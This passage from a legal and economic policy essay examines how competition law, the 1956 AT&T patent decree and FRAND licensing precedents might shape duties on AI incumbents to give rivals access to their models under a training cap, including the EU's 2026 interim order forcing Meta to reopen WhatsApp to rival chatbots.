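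Fernando Castillo de la Torre, a Commission lawyer giving his personal views, stresses in his slides *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025) that Bronner protects the incentive to build facilities for one's own business. An owner that builds a platform for others has already accepted the cost expecting others to use it, so a duty to give them access disrupts its plans less.

The claimant still has to show, with tangible evidence, that the refusal is capable of restricting competition, and any doubt benefits the accused company. But the claimant need not show that the refusal actually did so. JuicePass, for example, might have grown faster with access. In a new or fast-changing market, a competition authority can proceed without defining the market's exact boundaries, which would help in AI cases.

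The Court accepted two main reasons for refusing access when no suitable template exists: it might endanger the platform's security or integrity, or it might be technically impossible. Otherwise, the owner has to develop the template within a reasonable time and may charge for it where appropriate. The payment should reflect the claimant's needs, the actual cost and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit. Failure to answer a request is evidence against the owner.

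Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) describes this as a positive obligation because Google had to create something that did not yet exist. Castillo de la Torre thinks the more dramatic predictions about the ruling are overblown, and notes that earlier cases, including Microsoft, also required owners to act. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

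### Models sold through an API and models never released

A model sold through an API resembles Android Auto more than the newspaper delivery scheme in Bronner. Its owner publishes instructions for developers, sets prices and invites them to build products. If a dominant incumbent refused access to a legal-software company because the incumbent was planning its own legal product, the company would have a good argument that it need not prove access was indispensable.

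The resemblance is imperfect because a template is mostly a one-off expense, while every API request uses chips. An incumbent with no spare chips would say it could not serve another customer. The Court allowed Google time to develop a template, and by analogy a full data centre might justify a waiting list. A permanent refusal would be harder to justify while the incumbent kept adding capacity for its own products.

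Security could also be a stronger defence in AI cases, but the Court's wording concerns danger to the platform itself. An incumbent might worry more that a customer would use the model to attack other people's computers. A court might well accept that reason too, but a cap statute could remove the doubt by listing the risks that justify refusing access.

Even if an incumbent sells API access, a rival that demanded a copy of the weights would be asking for something the incumbent had never offered to outsiders, so Bronner and perhaps the extra intellectual-property conditions would apply.

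Bronner also covers a model used only inside the company that trained it. That gives an incumbent a reason never to release a grandfathered model, much as Trinko does in the United States. The difficult case is an incumbent that sells an older model through its API and keeps a stronger one for itself. An access seeker would argue that the API is the platform and the stronger model is a missing feature, like Google's missing template. The incumbent would answer that Enel wanted to connect to the existing Android Auto, whereas the access seeker wants a different product. The incumbent probably has the better argument if it trained the stronger model separately for its own use. The outcome is less certain if it trained the model to sell and then changed its mind, because Castillo de la Torre says the relevant purpose is the one the owner had when it decided to develop.

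European law also restricts an incumbent that supplies its rivals on bad terms. Suppose it sells a chatbot subscription for €20 a month but charges a rival €25 for the same usage through the API. A rival as efficient as the incumbent would lose at least €5 on each customer. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and under the Court's TeliaSonera judgment the claimant does not have to prove that the input is indispensable.

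### Zapata Sevilla's case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla wrote before the Android Auto judgment, when it was already unclear which test would apply to AI models. He expects access disputes mainly over the most capable general-purpose models, since smaller ones face more competition and open models give customers an alternative. If one company's model became essential to other software businesses, he thinks Article 102 could deal with a refusal to give them access. He wants courts to apply it strictly because he is concerned about investment.

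A company that develops a model may earn much of its return in neighbouring markets, for example by adding the model to its office software. If it has to give competitors the same capability, it has less reason to improve the model. Compulsory access would therefore increase competition between current applications, but could lead to weaker models later.

Zapata Sevilla considers the legal scholar Inge Graef's objection that a dominant platform is unlikely to be displaced if customers cannot easily leave it, so the law should put more weight on competition among the businesses that depend on it. Others argue that large technology companies have already earned enough to cover their research. Zapata Sevilla replies that their successes must also pay for failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. This is a fair point about risk, but it does not show how much exclusivity the companies need.

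He also opposes a special access regulation for AI. Governments expected telecommunications rules that promoted competition to become unnecessary as markets opened, but he writes that those rules were still expanding more than twenty years after liberalisation. An access regulation would also affect claims under Article 102. Under the Slovak Telekom judgment, a claimant does not have to meet the strict conditions for a refusal to deal if another law already requires the company to give access.

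This is nearly the reverse of Trinko, so a cap statute with an access duty could rule out antitrust claims for access in the United States and make them easier in Europe. An incumbent operating in both might face only a regulator in the United States but both a regulator and a competition authority in Europe.

Zapata Sevilla's own test focuses on why the incumbent refused access. Courts would relax the indispensability requirement but find an abuse only if the refusal's only plausible purpose was to exclude competition. They would look for objective evidence of that purpose, such as the incumbent giving up short-term profit, as in Aspen Skiing.

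The Android Auto judgment casts doubt on this proposal for models already open to outsiders. The Court held that the owner's property rights, freedom of contract and need for incentives to invest do not justify keeping the Bronner condition in such cases. The Court also considers whether a refusal can harm competition, so an owner that refuses for an ordinary commercial reason could still lose. The owner's right to charge for access is the main remaining protection for the incentives that concern Zapata Sevilla. The strict Bronner standard still applies to a model built solely for internal use.

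A training cap would also weaken his suggestion that indispensability may be too demanding a requirement in digital markets. He reasons that no legal or physical limits prevent companies from creating alternatives, but a cap would legally limit the creation of alternatives to a grandfathered model.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, has since applied similar reasoning to an AI market. In this case, AI companies are seeking access to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, rather than to an AI model.

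Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API. Until October 2025 the API's terms did not restrict general-purpose AI assistants, so people could message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke on WhatsApp. On October 15 Meta introduced a policy banning these assistants, and from January 15, 2026, only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. The complainants included the Californian developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish company, according to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

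Italy's competition authority acted first. In November it extended an existing investigation of Meta to cover the new terms and began work on a temporary order, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The Commission opened its own case in December and sent Meta formal objections on February 9. It announced in *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) that it intended to reverse the exclusion while it investigated.

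Meta readmitted the assistants on March 4, but charged a fee. In April, the Commission proposed restoring the terms that had applied before October 15 (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). In May, Meta offered one month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

On June 9 the Commission imposed interim measures on Meta. These are temporary orders that it can issue only when there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) reports its preliminary findings that WhatsApp had been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, that Meta had refused access to infrastructure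 "developed for and previously open to third parties", and that Meta's fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. The quoted description closely follows Android Auto.

Meta had five working days to restore free access. If it disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order would last until the investigation ended, or until June 2029 at the latest. She argued that an ordinary investigation might finish only after the market already had a winner. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

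Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would get a paid business product for free while many European companies paid for it (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because a fee that ruins a start-up might be trivial for OpenAI. Ribera said the fee was not economically sustainable for competitors, but gave no details at the time. She denied any protectionist aim and noted that half the complainants were American.

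The order restores the terms Meta had chosen before the dispute, including free access, so the Commission does not have to calculate a price while it investigates. A final decision could still allow a fee, as the Court did in Android Auto.

The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access. The order still depended on the outcome of the main investigation, which has no legal deadline.

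If an incumbent cut off an AI company's API access, the company could ask for the same remedy. The earlier price list would provide temporary terms, although falling computing costs could soon make its prices too high. The WhatsApp order came just under eight months after Meta announced its ban, which is fast for a competition case but more than half of the 15-month lead in the earlier example. The remedy would not help a company seeking a model that its owner has never released, because there are no previous terms to restore.

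### The reach of the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes duties on large platforms, whether or not they have committed an abuse. It applies only to companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, and only for listed services, including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. General-purpose AI models are not on the list, as Zapata Sevilla pointed out in 2024. An incumbent therefore has no duty under the Act to supply its model merely because the model is powerful or widely used.

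The Act reaches generative AI indirectly. About a month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission issued binding measures requiring Google to give competing AI assistants fairer conditions on Android, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Again, the AI companies were seeking access to another company's platform. As of late 2026, it is less clear whether the Act covers a generative AI service in its own right. The service would have to fit a listed category, perhaps as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and its owner would have to be a designated gatekeeper for it. A chatbot could conceivably meet those conditions while the model behind it remained outside the Act.

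Some scholars want to fill this gap. Philipp Hacker, Johann Cordes and Janina Rochon have proposed amending the Act to secure access to general-purpose models. Tekla Emborg and Jacob Schaal would treat the AI Act's category of models with "systemic risk" as a sign of market power and attach special duties to it. Zapata Sevilla calls the category a reasonable but imperfect proxy and says there is currently no legal basis for using it this way. Under a training cap, the category would be a poor guide to which developers should have to share their models. It could include several at-cap models that compete with one another. If the cap were as low as the MIRI draft's, the category could also miss a grandfathered model, because that model might fall below the AI Act's computation threshold.

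## The 1956 order that opened Bell's patents

Even if a court or regulator orders access, rivals may do little with it. The best-studied test is a 1956 settlement in which the American telephone company AT&T agreed to let other companies use its existing patents for free. AT&T had to share its technology but kept its telephone monopoly, and an AI incumbent could end up in a similar position under a training cap with an access duty. Other companies invented more because of the settlement, but few of the additional inventions were in telephone equipment.

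### Why the government sued

AT&T headed the Bell System, a group of companies. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that the group's operating companies controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls in the United States and 85% of those for local calls. These companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T company, Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90% of the equipment market. Bell Labs, a research subsidiary, supplied the technology and invented the transistor in 1947.

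In January 1949 the government sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act. It alleged that they had shut competitors out of the equipment market through exclusive supply contracts and refusals to license patents. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies, require AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding, and require the Bell System to license its patents at reasonable rates.

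Of these three demands, only patent licensing survived. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep the Bell System together. Harold Greene, a later judge in the AT&T litigation, recounts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983) that in 1953 the Attorney General told AT&T's general counsel that a way should be found to "get rid of the case". The Secretary of Defense then sent the Attorney General a letter, written by AT&T, opposing the separation of Western Electric.

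In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents at reasonable rates as its main concession. By then its shares had gained about 11% relative to other large companies, which suggests investors considered this a good bargain. An AI incumbent might likewise offer to share some technology if that helped it avoid a break-up.

### The terms of the decree

The court approved the settlement, known as a consent decree, on January 24, 1956. Western Electric (1964) later printed the full text in a handbook for its new managers. The decree let any applicant license any or all Bell patents and use them to make any equipment. Licences were free for patents issued before the decree and carried a reasonable royalty for later ones. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licences with Bell, got the older patents free only if they licensed their own to Bell on the same basis.

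The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the net sales price, with lower rates for companies that licensed patents to Bell in return. Under the decree, Bell could still ask an applicant for licences to patents useful in telephone equipment, but it had to pay a reasonable royalty for them.

If the two sides could not agree on a royalty within 90 days, either could ask the court to set one. Bell had to prove that its proposed rate was reasonable, and the court could set a temporary rate while it decided. An AI access duty would need similar rules, because a start-up could run out of money while it argued about the price.

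Patents seldom include everything a manufacturer needs to make an invention, so the decree also entitled American licensees to Western Electric's manufacturing drawings and specifications for equipment it made for the Bell System. Western Electric could charge for collecting and copying this information, plus a reasonable share of the development cost, and could require licensees to keep it confidential. The government could restrict its release on national security grounds.

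The decree also limited AT&T to selling communications services whose prices were publicly regulated, with a few exceptions such as work for the government. After three years, Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used. Bell therefore could not compete in most of the other industries that gained free use of its patents.

Technology later blurred this boundary. In 1981 the communications regulator wanted AT&T to sell telephones, computer terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary, but the Justice Department thought the decree forbade it. AT&T risked breaking one of the two orders whatever it did, so Judge Vincent Biunno had to interpret the decree in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). A law that let AI incumbents sell models but not applications might run into this problem much sooner, because a new model can often do work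 that used to need a separate application.

### What other companies invented

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's, because an inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it after the licence became free. They used Bell patents published before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell patented. They compared 4,533 of these with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations.

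Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups at nearly the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, that amounts to roughly 940 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion, assuming none would have existed without the decree.

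The rise began a year before the decree, probably because companies expected it. Bell expected it too, and from early 1955 its pending patents took longer to issue than comparable ones. This is consistent with Bell delaying them past the cut-off date so it could charge for them. An access duty that covered only AI models already on sale would give incumbents a similar reason to delay releases.

Citations could also have risen because interest in Bell's fields of research surged. To check this, Watzinger and colleagues looked at General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, a telephone company that already shared patents with Bell. These four companies gained little or nothing from the decree, and they did not cite Bell's patents more often. This makes it more likely that free licensing caused the increase among other companies.

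Young and small inventors, including individuals, produced about 70% of the increase in citations to Bell's patents. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell often wanted other companies' patents in exchange for its own, and small firms had few to offer. Small AI companies similarly have little to offer when they negotiate with an incumbent.

Being able to get a licence on standard terms may have mattered more than a low price. Bell began licensing the transistor in 1952, partly to avoid provoking the government during the lawsuit. It invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course with a factory visit, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each in advance royalties. Citations to transistor-related patents rose by about 52% from 1953, with no further jump when the royalties fell to zero in 1956. Watzinger and colleagues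 warn against relying on the 52% estimate, because the transistor was so exceptional that no other patents make a good comparison.

### Why telecommunications gained little

Almost all the extra citations came from patents in other industries. Even with free patents, an independent telephone maker had few customers, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing does not open a market if the incumbent still controls access to customers. The 2020 published version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* also finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

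The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Young and small inventors' telecommunications patents seldom cited Bell's patents before the decree. The 2017 estimates imply that they would have cited each Bell patent about 0.009 times a year without the decree, and that the decree added 0.003. For the same inventors' patents in other fields, the figures are about 0.035 and 0.011, so both increases are about a third. The telecommunications estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the same proportional increase as in other fields. The history of Bell's exclusionary conduct is better evidence that the market stayed closed.

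AI companies would usually face a smaller obstacle, because they can sell to the public over the internet without an incumbent's permission. But some incumbents also control office software, phones or messaging apps, and the WhatsApp dispute shows how much access to those can matter. If the pattern of the Bell case held, an access duty would most help businesses in fields the incumbent does not enter, such as specialised medical software, and would be less help to a rival general-purpose chatbot.

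### Limits of the Bell study

Citations measure whether other inventors built on Bell's patents, but not whether customers got better or cheaper products. Patent examiners also add some citations. The patents in the main comparison had only about four years left on average in 1956. An AI model as old as those patents would probably be worth very little, so an access duty would have to work much faster.

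The study also doesn't show whether compulsory sharing discourages the owner from investing. Bell cited its own earlier patents less often after the decree, but the decline was less than a third of the increase in citations by other companies. Its research spending stayed roughly constant as a share of revenue. But Bell was a regulated monopoly with little reason to cut research, and it could still charge for its new patents. AI companies have neither guaranteed customers nor regulated returns, so compulsory sharing might discourage their investment more.

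In a separate long-run comparison, companies other than Bell filed about 25% more patents between 1955 and 1960 in the narrow fields where Bell had freed at least one patent than would be expected from related fields where it had freed none. But the difference started to widen in 1953, before anyone could use the patents for free. The early licensing of the transistor may explain part of this, although Watzinger and colleagues still find an increase when they exclude computer patents.

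### German patents after the First World War

In an earlier case, after the First World War, the US government licensed German-owned patents to American companies under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare changes in patenting by American inventors in areas of chemistry with and without compulsory licences. Licensing increased domestic invention by about 20%, close to the Bell result despite the different technology, period and owners.

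The comparison removes influences that affected all of American chemistry equally, such as a general rise in research spending. It cannot fully remove influences that favoured the licensed areas, such as wartime shortages, if these were worst there. Moser and Voena also counted patents, which are weak evidence of the price or quality of the products.

The German case has another weakness as a model for AI. The patent owners were foreign companies from a defeated country, and the United States did not protect their position in the American market. Unlike a telephone maker under the Bell decree, an American dye maker with a licence therefore did not face an entrenched patent owner at home.

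The German case offers more evidence about the owners' incentives. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, companies whose patents the United States had licensed applied for 0.42 more patents a year in the affected fields than other German companies, compared with an earlier average of 0.46. The increase was largest in fields that previously had little competition, which suggests that new rivals pushed the owners to invent more.

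This is encouraging for an access duty, but these companies had lost control of patents in one foreign country and could still use them at home. An AI incumbent would probably have to supply rivals in its main market.

### From patents to AI models

Anyone could already read Bell's patents, and the 1956 decree removed the legal risk of using them. An AI incumbent keeps its weights and most of its training methods secret, so legal permission alone would give an access seeker nothing. The incumbent would have to hand over weights or training methods, or run the model for the access seeker.

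Adding a user also costs more with an AI model than with a patent. A thousand companies can use the same patent without interfering with one another, and adding a licensee cost Bell almost nothing. Each request to an AI model takes chip time that could have served somebody else. If an incumbent had to provide free API access, it would lose money on each request, and customers would have no reason to limit their use. The price would have to cover at least the running costs, and the duty would need a rule for rationing capacity when the chips were full.

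A weights licence is more like a patent licence than API access is, because copying the weights costs almost nothing and the licensee provides its own chips. Both licences also let the licensee examine and change the technology. An API customer can build products on a model but cannot see how it works, so the rise in follow-on invention after 1956 is better evidence for sharing weights or methods than for API access.

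The nearest equivalent of the Bell decree might be an order to disclose and license training methods. It would use none of the incumbent's chips, and it could help newcomers train a better model within the cap. The transistor's history suggests that documents alone might not be enough. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger conclude in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that both the patent licences and Bell's teaching sessions played important roles in the transistor's spread. Such an order would also conflict with the MIRI draft's limits on research into training methods.

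The decree's cut-off date would be easier to copy. A cap statute could set a low price for models that existed when the cap took effect, which their owners had already paid to train, and a higher price for later improvements. Each Bell patent had an issue date, but a company can keep post-training an old model for years, so the statute would have to define when an updated version counts as new.

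## Licensing standard-essential patents on fair terms

AT&T opened its patents because the government had sued it, whereas most companies with patents on mobile-phone technology promise in advance to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A law giving access seekers a right to use an AI model would probably use the same phrase. Courts have had to decide what prices meet those terms, and the amounts they set for the same patents have differed by hundreds of millions of dollars.

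### Why patent owners make the promise

A technical standard is a published specification that lets different companies' products work together. Any 5G phone can connect to any 5G network on the same frequencies because both follow the same standard. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the patented invention. Under the definition used by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), avoiding the patent must be impossible for technical reasons, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* in a dispute between Apple and the patent owner Optis. A patent does not become essential merely because the alternatives cost more.

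Suppose engineers drafting a standard can choose between two ways of correcting transmission errors, and the patented one would save 10 cents a phone. Before they choose, the patent's owner cannot charge more than 10 cents. Once the standard requires the patented method and manufacturers have designed their chips around it, switching to the other method might cost them $5 a phone. The owner could then demand nearly $5 for an invention worth 10 cents, which lawyers call **hold-up**.

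When ETSI learns of a patent that may be essential to a standard, it tries to prevent hold-up by asking the owner to undertake within three months, in writing and irrevocably, to license it on FRAND terms. This undertaking is a condition of inclusion in the standard, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Tesla, Inc and another (Appellants) v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026). Owners usually agree because inclusion guarantees a market and a technology left out may disappear.

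Manufacturers can abuse the system too. A company can build phones from the published standard without paying, and the patent owner then has to sue. Refusing a reasonable licence or dragging out the talks is called **hold-out**. A third problem, **royalty stacking**, arises because one phone uses patents from many owners. If fifty owners each asked for 1% of the phone's price, royalties would take half of it, even though no single demand looks extreme.

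Experts disagree about how common hold-up is. A group of American judges, former officials and academics argued in *Response to United Kingdom Intellectual Property Office Open Consultation* (2025) that it is rare. They cite studies in which phone makers' total royalties were consistently below 10%, and a count of at least 54 cases in which courts in five countries found hold-out. A study by Love, Lefouili and Helmers reported hold-up in American lawsuits, but the group objects that the study counted defendants' accusations and patent owners' requests for injunctions, neither of which proves hold-up.

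That criticism is reasonable, but the low royalties come from an industry in which the main patent owners had already promised FRAND terms. They are weak evidence of what an owner would charge without such a promise, which AI incumbents have not made.

### How courts calculate a rate

ETSI leaves the price to the parties. If they cannot agree, a court usually bases the price on comparable licences, a top-down calculation, or both.

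In the first method, the court looks for earlier deals over similar patents and adjusts for the differences. Many of those deals are lump sums covering several years, so experts have to convert them into a price per phone. RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case* describes a case in which they did this.

In Unwired Planet v. Huawei (2017), the English judge Colin Birss based his royalty calculation on Ericsson's licences because Unwired Planet had acquired its patents from Ericsson. The result is therefore fair only if those licences were fair. He put Ericsson's rate for 4G at 0.80% of a device's price and valued Unwired Planet's patents at 7.69% of Ericsson's. Multiplying the two gives about 0.062%, or 31 cents on a $500 phone.

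The top-down method starts with what all the essential patents should cost together and gives each owner a share:

*royalty per phone = phone price × total royalty rate × owner's share of the essential patents*

Suppose a phone sells for $200, the total royalty for all essential patents should be 10% of the price, and one owner holds 20 of the 1,000 equally valuable essential patents. The owner's royalty is $200 × 10% × 2%, or 40 cents a phone, which comes to $4 million on ten million phones. If courts apply the same total to every owner, royalties cannot stack above $20 a phone, because the owners' shares add up to 100%.

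However, somebody has to choose the 10% and count the patents. ETSI does not check whether the patents companies declare are essential, and companies declare too many because a larger count can bring a larger royalty. If the court in this example used a list padded with 1,000 inessential patents from other companies, the owner's royalty would fall to 20 cents.

In 2026 the Munich Regional Court used the method in a dispute over what Samsung should pay the Chinese company ZTE. It multiplied an average phone price of $170 by a total royalty of 8% and a ZTE share of 5.7%, which gives about 77.5 cents a phone before adjustments. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) points out that the court cited no evidence for the 8%.

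### How far apart the figures can be

In Microsoft v. Motorola (2013), Motorola had asked for 2.25% of the price of each Xbox console for its Wi-Fi patents, which is $4.50 on a $200 console. Judge James Robart of the federal court in Seattle set that royalty at 3.471 cents per console and the royalty for Motorola's video-compression patents at 0.555 cents per unit. The two rates came to about $1.8 million a year. Microsoft had argued for just over $1 million, while Motorola had sought as much as $4 billion.

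Courts can also disagree with one another. On May 1, 2026, the English High Court decided that Samsung should pay ZTE $392 million for five years, and a court in Chongqing accepted ZTE's offer of $731 million for six, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026). Per year, the Chinese figure is about 55% higher. The Munich court said it would have set $640 million.

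Much of the difference came from the choice of evidence. The English judge relied on a 2020 licence between ZTE and Apple. ZTE had negotiated it from a weak position, partly because of American sanctions, so the judge in effect raised the figure by 21%, as Comparative Patent Remedies (2026) explains. The Munich judges thought the same circumstances made the licence useless as a comparison, although they had not seen it.

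In *Samsung Electronics Co, Ltd v ZTE Corporation*, the High Court noted that Samsung had wanted the English court to decide the licence terms, while ZTE had wanted the court in Chongqing to do so. If several countries required AI incumbents to offer "fair" prices without saying how to calculate them, incumbents and access seekers would have the same reason to race to different courts.

### Negotiating under Huawei v. ZTE

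A patent owner's strongest threat is an injunction, a court order to stop selling the product. In Huawei v. ZTE (2015), the European Court of Justice considered when a dominant owner that has promised FRAND terms can seek one without abusing its position. It set out these steps:

1. The owner tells the manufacturer which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The manufacturer says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
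3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The manufacturer accepts, or promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the manufacturer provides security for its past and future use, such as a bank guarantee or a deposit.

The two sides can then agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. Meanwhile, the manufacturer may dispute that the patent is valid or essential. If the manufacturer stalls, it risks an injunction, though the owner may lose the right to one by skipping its own steps. English courts use a similar threat. The Court of Appeal's *Optis v Apple* (2025) explains that the owner can insist on an injunction in the United Kingdom if a manufacturer refuses a FRAND licence.

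These steps would need changing for AI because delay would hurt the party seeking access instead of the owner. A phone maker already uses the patented invention while it negotiates, so the patent owner waits for money. An AI access seeker can't use the model until the incumbent opens an account or hands over the weights, so the incumbent could prolong negotiations with repeated offers and lose little.

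One solution would be to start access at the fifth step, at a provisional price like the temporary rates the Bell decree allowed. The final ruling would then raise or lower that price as needed. English courts have begun to set terms for interim patent licences, and WilmerHale describes an approach in which a later decision can adjust the interim rate.

### Who may claim a licence

A promise to license patents on fair terms leaves open who is entitled to a license. Qualcomm owns essential patents and sells the modem chips that connect phones to mobile networks. It licensed its patents to phone makers but refused to license them to rival chip makers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Qualcomm in 2017, partly over this refusal.

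Qualcomm had a financial reason to license only phone makers. Under American law, a patent owner that authorises the sale of a product generally cannot charge later buyers for using the same patents. If Qualcomm had licensed a rival's $20 chip, it could not have collected a royalty from the company that put the chip in a $400 phone. A 5% royalty would have earned it $1 on the chip instead of $20 on the phone.

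Supporters of licensing every applicant argue that the FRAND promise covers anyone who implements the standard, and that a chip maker should not depend on a competitor's tolerance. Qualcomm answered that rival chip makers did not need licences. It did not enforce its patents against them, and it collected its royalties from phone makers.

Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in 2019 and ordered Qualcomm to license rival chip makers. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her decision in 2020, holding that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals and that the Aspen Skiing exception did not apply. It said that if Qualcomm had broken its FRAND promises, the remedy lay in contract or patent law. It did not decide whether those promises covered chip makers. A German court put a similar question to the European Court of Justice in a dispute between Nokia and the carmaker Daimler,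 but the companies settled in 2021 before the European court answered.

In AI, application builders correspond to the phone makers, and rival model developers to the chip makers. An incumbent might accept a duty to supply hospitals and legal-software companies through its API but refuse to give a competitor its weights. Hovenkamp's distinction between secondary and primary refusals would support limiting the duty this way.

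Qualcomm's main defence would not work for an AI incumbent that keeps its weights secret, because merely declining to enforce its rights would give a rival developer nothing, except perhaps the freedom to distill the model. The Qualcomm decision suggests that American antitrust law would not give rivals a right to access if a cap statute left the question unclear.

### The 2026 British rulings and the withdrawn EU regulation

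The dispute between Optis and Apple shows how long it can take to find a fair price. Apple had offered $35 million in total, and Optis had asked for between 86 cents and $1.15 a device in two of its 2017 offers. Optis sued in London in February 2019. According to Solicitors Journal's *Optis v Apple*, the trial judge averaged 19 licences to estimate the total cost of all the essential patents and gave Optis a 0.38% share. This came to $56.43 million plus interest.

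The Court of Appeal rejected the averaging, looked for the best comparable licences and set a royalty of 15 cents a device. That came to $502 million, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. The total was nearly nine times the first award, but the rate was still less than a fifth of the lower price Optis had asked per device. A top-down check casts doubt on the rate, because if 15 cents pays for 0.38% of the essential patents, all of them together would cost about $40 a device, a figure that also appears in Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026).

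On December 2, 2026, the UK Supreme Court set aside both awards (McDermott's *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (2026)). It accepted that the Court of Appeal could calculate a rate itself (Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026)), but held that the judges had relied too heavily on a licence between Optis and Google. It also found that they were wrong to think a patent owner is entitled to the highest rate when several are fair (Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026)).

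The High Court must now set the price again, nearly eight years after the case began. Judge George Leggatt called that outcome "unappealing".

English courts have had the power to set worldwide licence terms since the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in Unwired Planet. In July 2026 the Supreme Court allowed Tesla to invoke that power against Avanci, a platform that offers carmakers a single licence to about 170,000 patents from some 65 owners. Only about 7% of the patents are British, according to Freshfields. Tesla thought Avanci's price of $32 a car was too high and asked the English courts to set a lower one.

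The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026), a research group, had urged the court to refuse, arguing that Avanci itself had promised nothing and that patent owners might leave such platforms if judges could set their prices. The Supreme Court sent the claim to trial without deciding whether the price was fair. The court found nothing in ETSI's wording to suggest that an owner's promise ends when the owner licenses through an agent. An AI access duty should address the same point, because an incumbent may sell its model through a cloud company that has made no promise of its own.

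The European Commission tried to make disputes less dependent on courts. In 2023 it proposed an EU register of essential patents and random checks on whether they were really essential, according to Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates*. The proposal also included a nearly mandatory procedure for determining rates. Euronews (2025) reported that the proposal was meant to help smaller companies negotiate with technology giants.

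The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. Parliament sued to annul the withdrawal, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its powers. Its members backed the lawsuit by 334 votes to 294. The specialist blog ip fray, in *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026), expects no ruling before 2027. Even if Parliament wins, the member states would still have to approve the proposal.

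### What an AI incumbent could get in exchange

A patent owner promises to license its patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms in return for its inclusion in the standard. An AI incumbent has made no comparable bargain, so a court could not simply hold it to FRAND terms. A cap statute could create one by forbidding the use of models trained above the limit, but exempting an existing model if its owner irrevocably undertook to supply access seekers on fair terms. In return, the owner could keep running a model that nobody else may lawfully train.

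The exchange would work less well for a model trained at the cap, because its owner needs no exemption and the government would have less to offer. A regulator could make the promise a condition of approval for large training runs, but that would also burden newcomers trying to catch up.

The government should obtain the undertaking before the cap takes effect. At that point it could credibly threaten to withhold the exemption, just as ETSI can still choose another technology if a patent owner refuses. Once hospitals and businesses had come to rely on the exempted model, switching it off would hurt them as well as its owner.

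ETSI's definition of intellectual property excludes trade secrets and confidential information, which are the main protections for private weights and training methods. An AI undertaking that copied ETSI's wording could therefore leave out what access seekers want. ICLE notes that under ETSI's policy, the licensing promise stays with a patent when its owner sells it. An AI undertaking should likewise bind anyone who buys the model.

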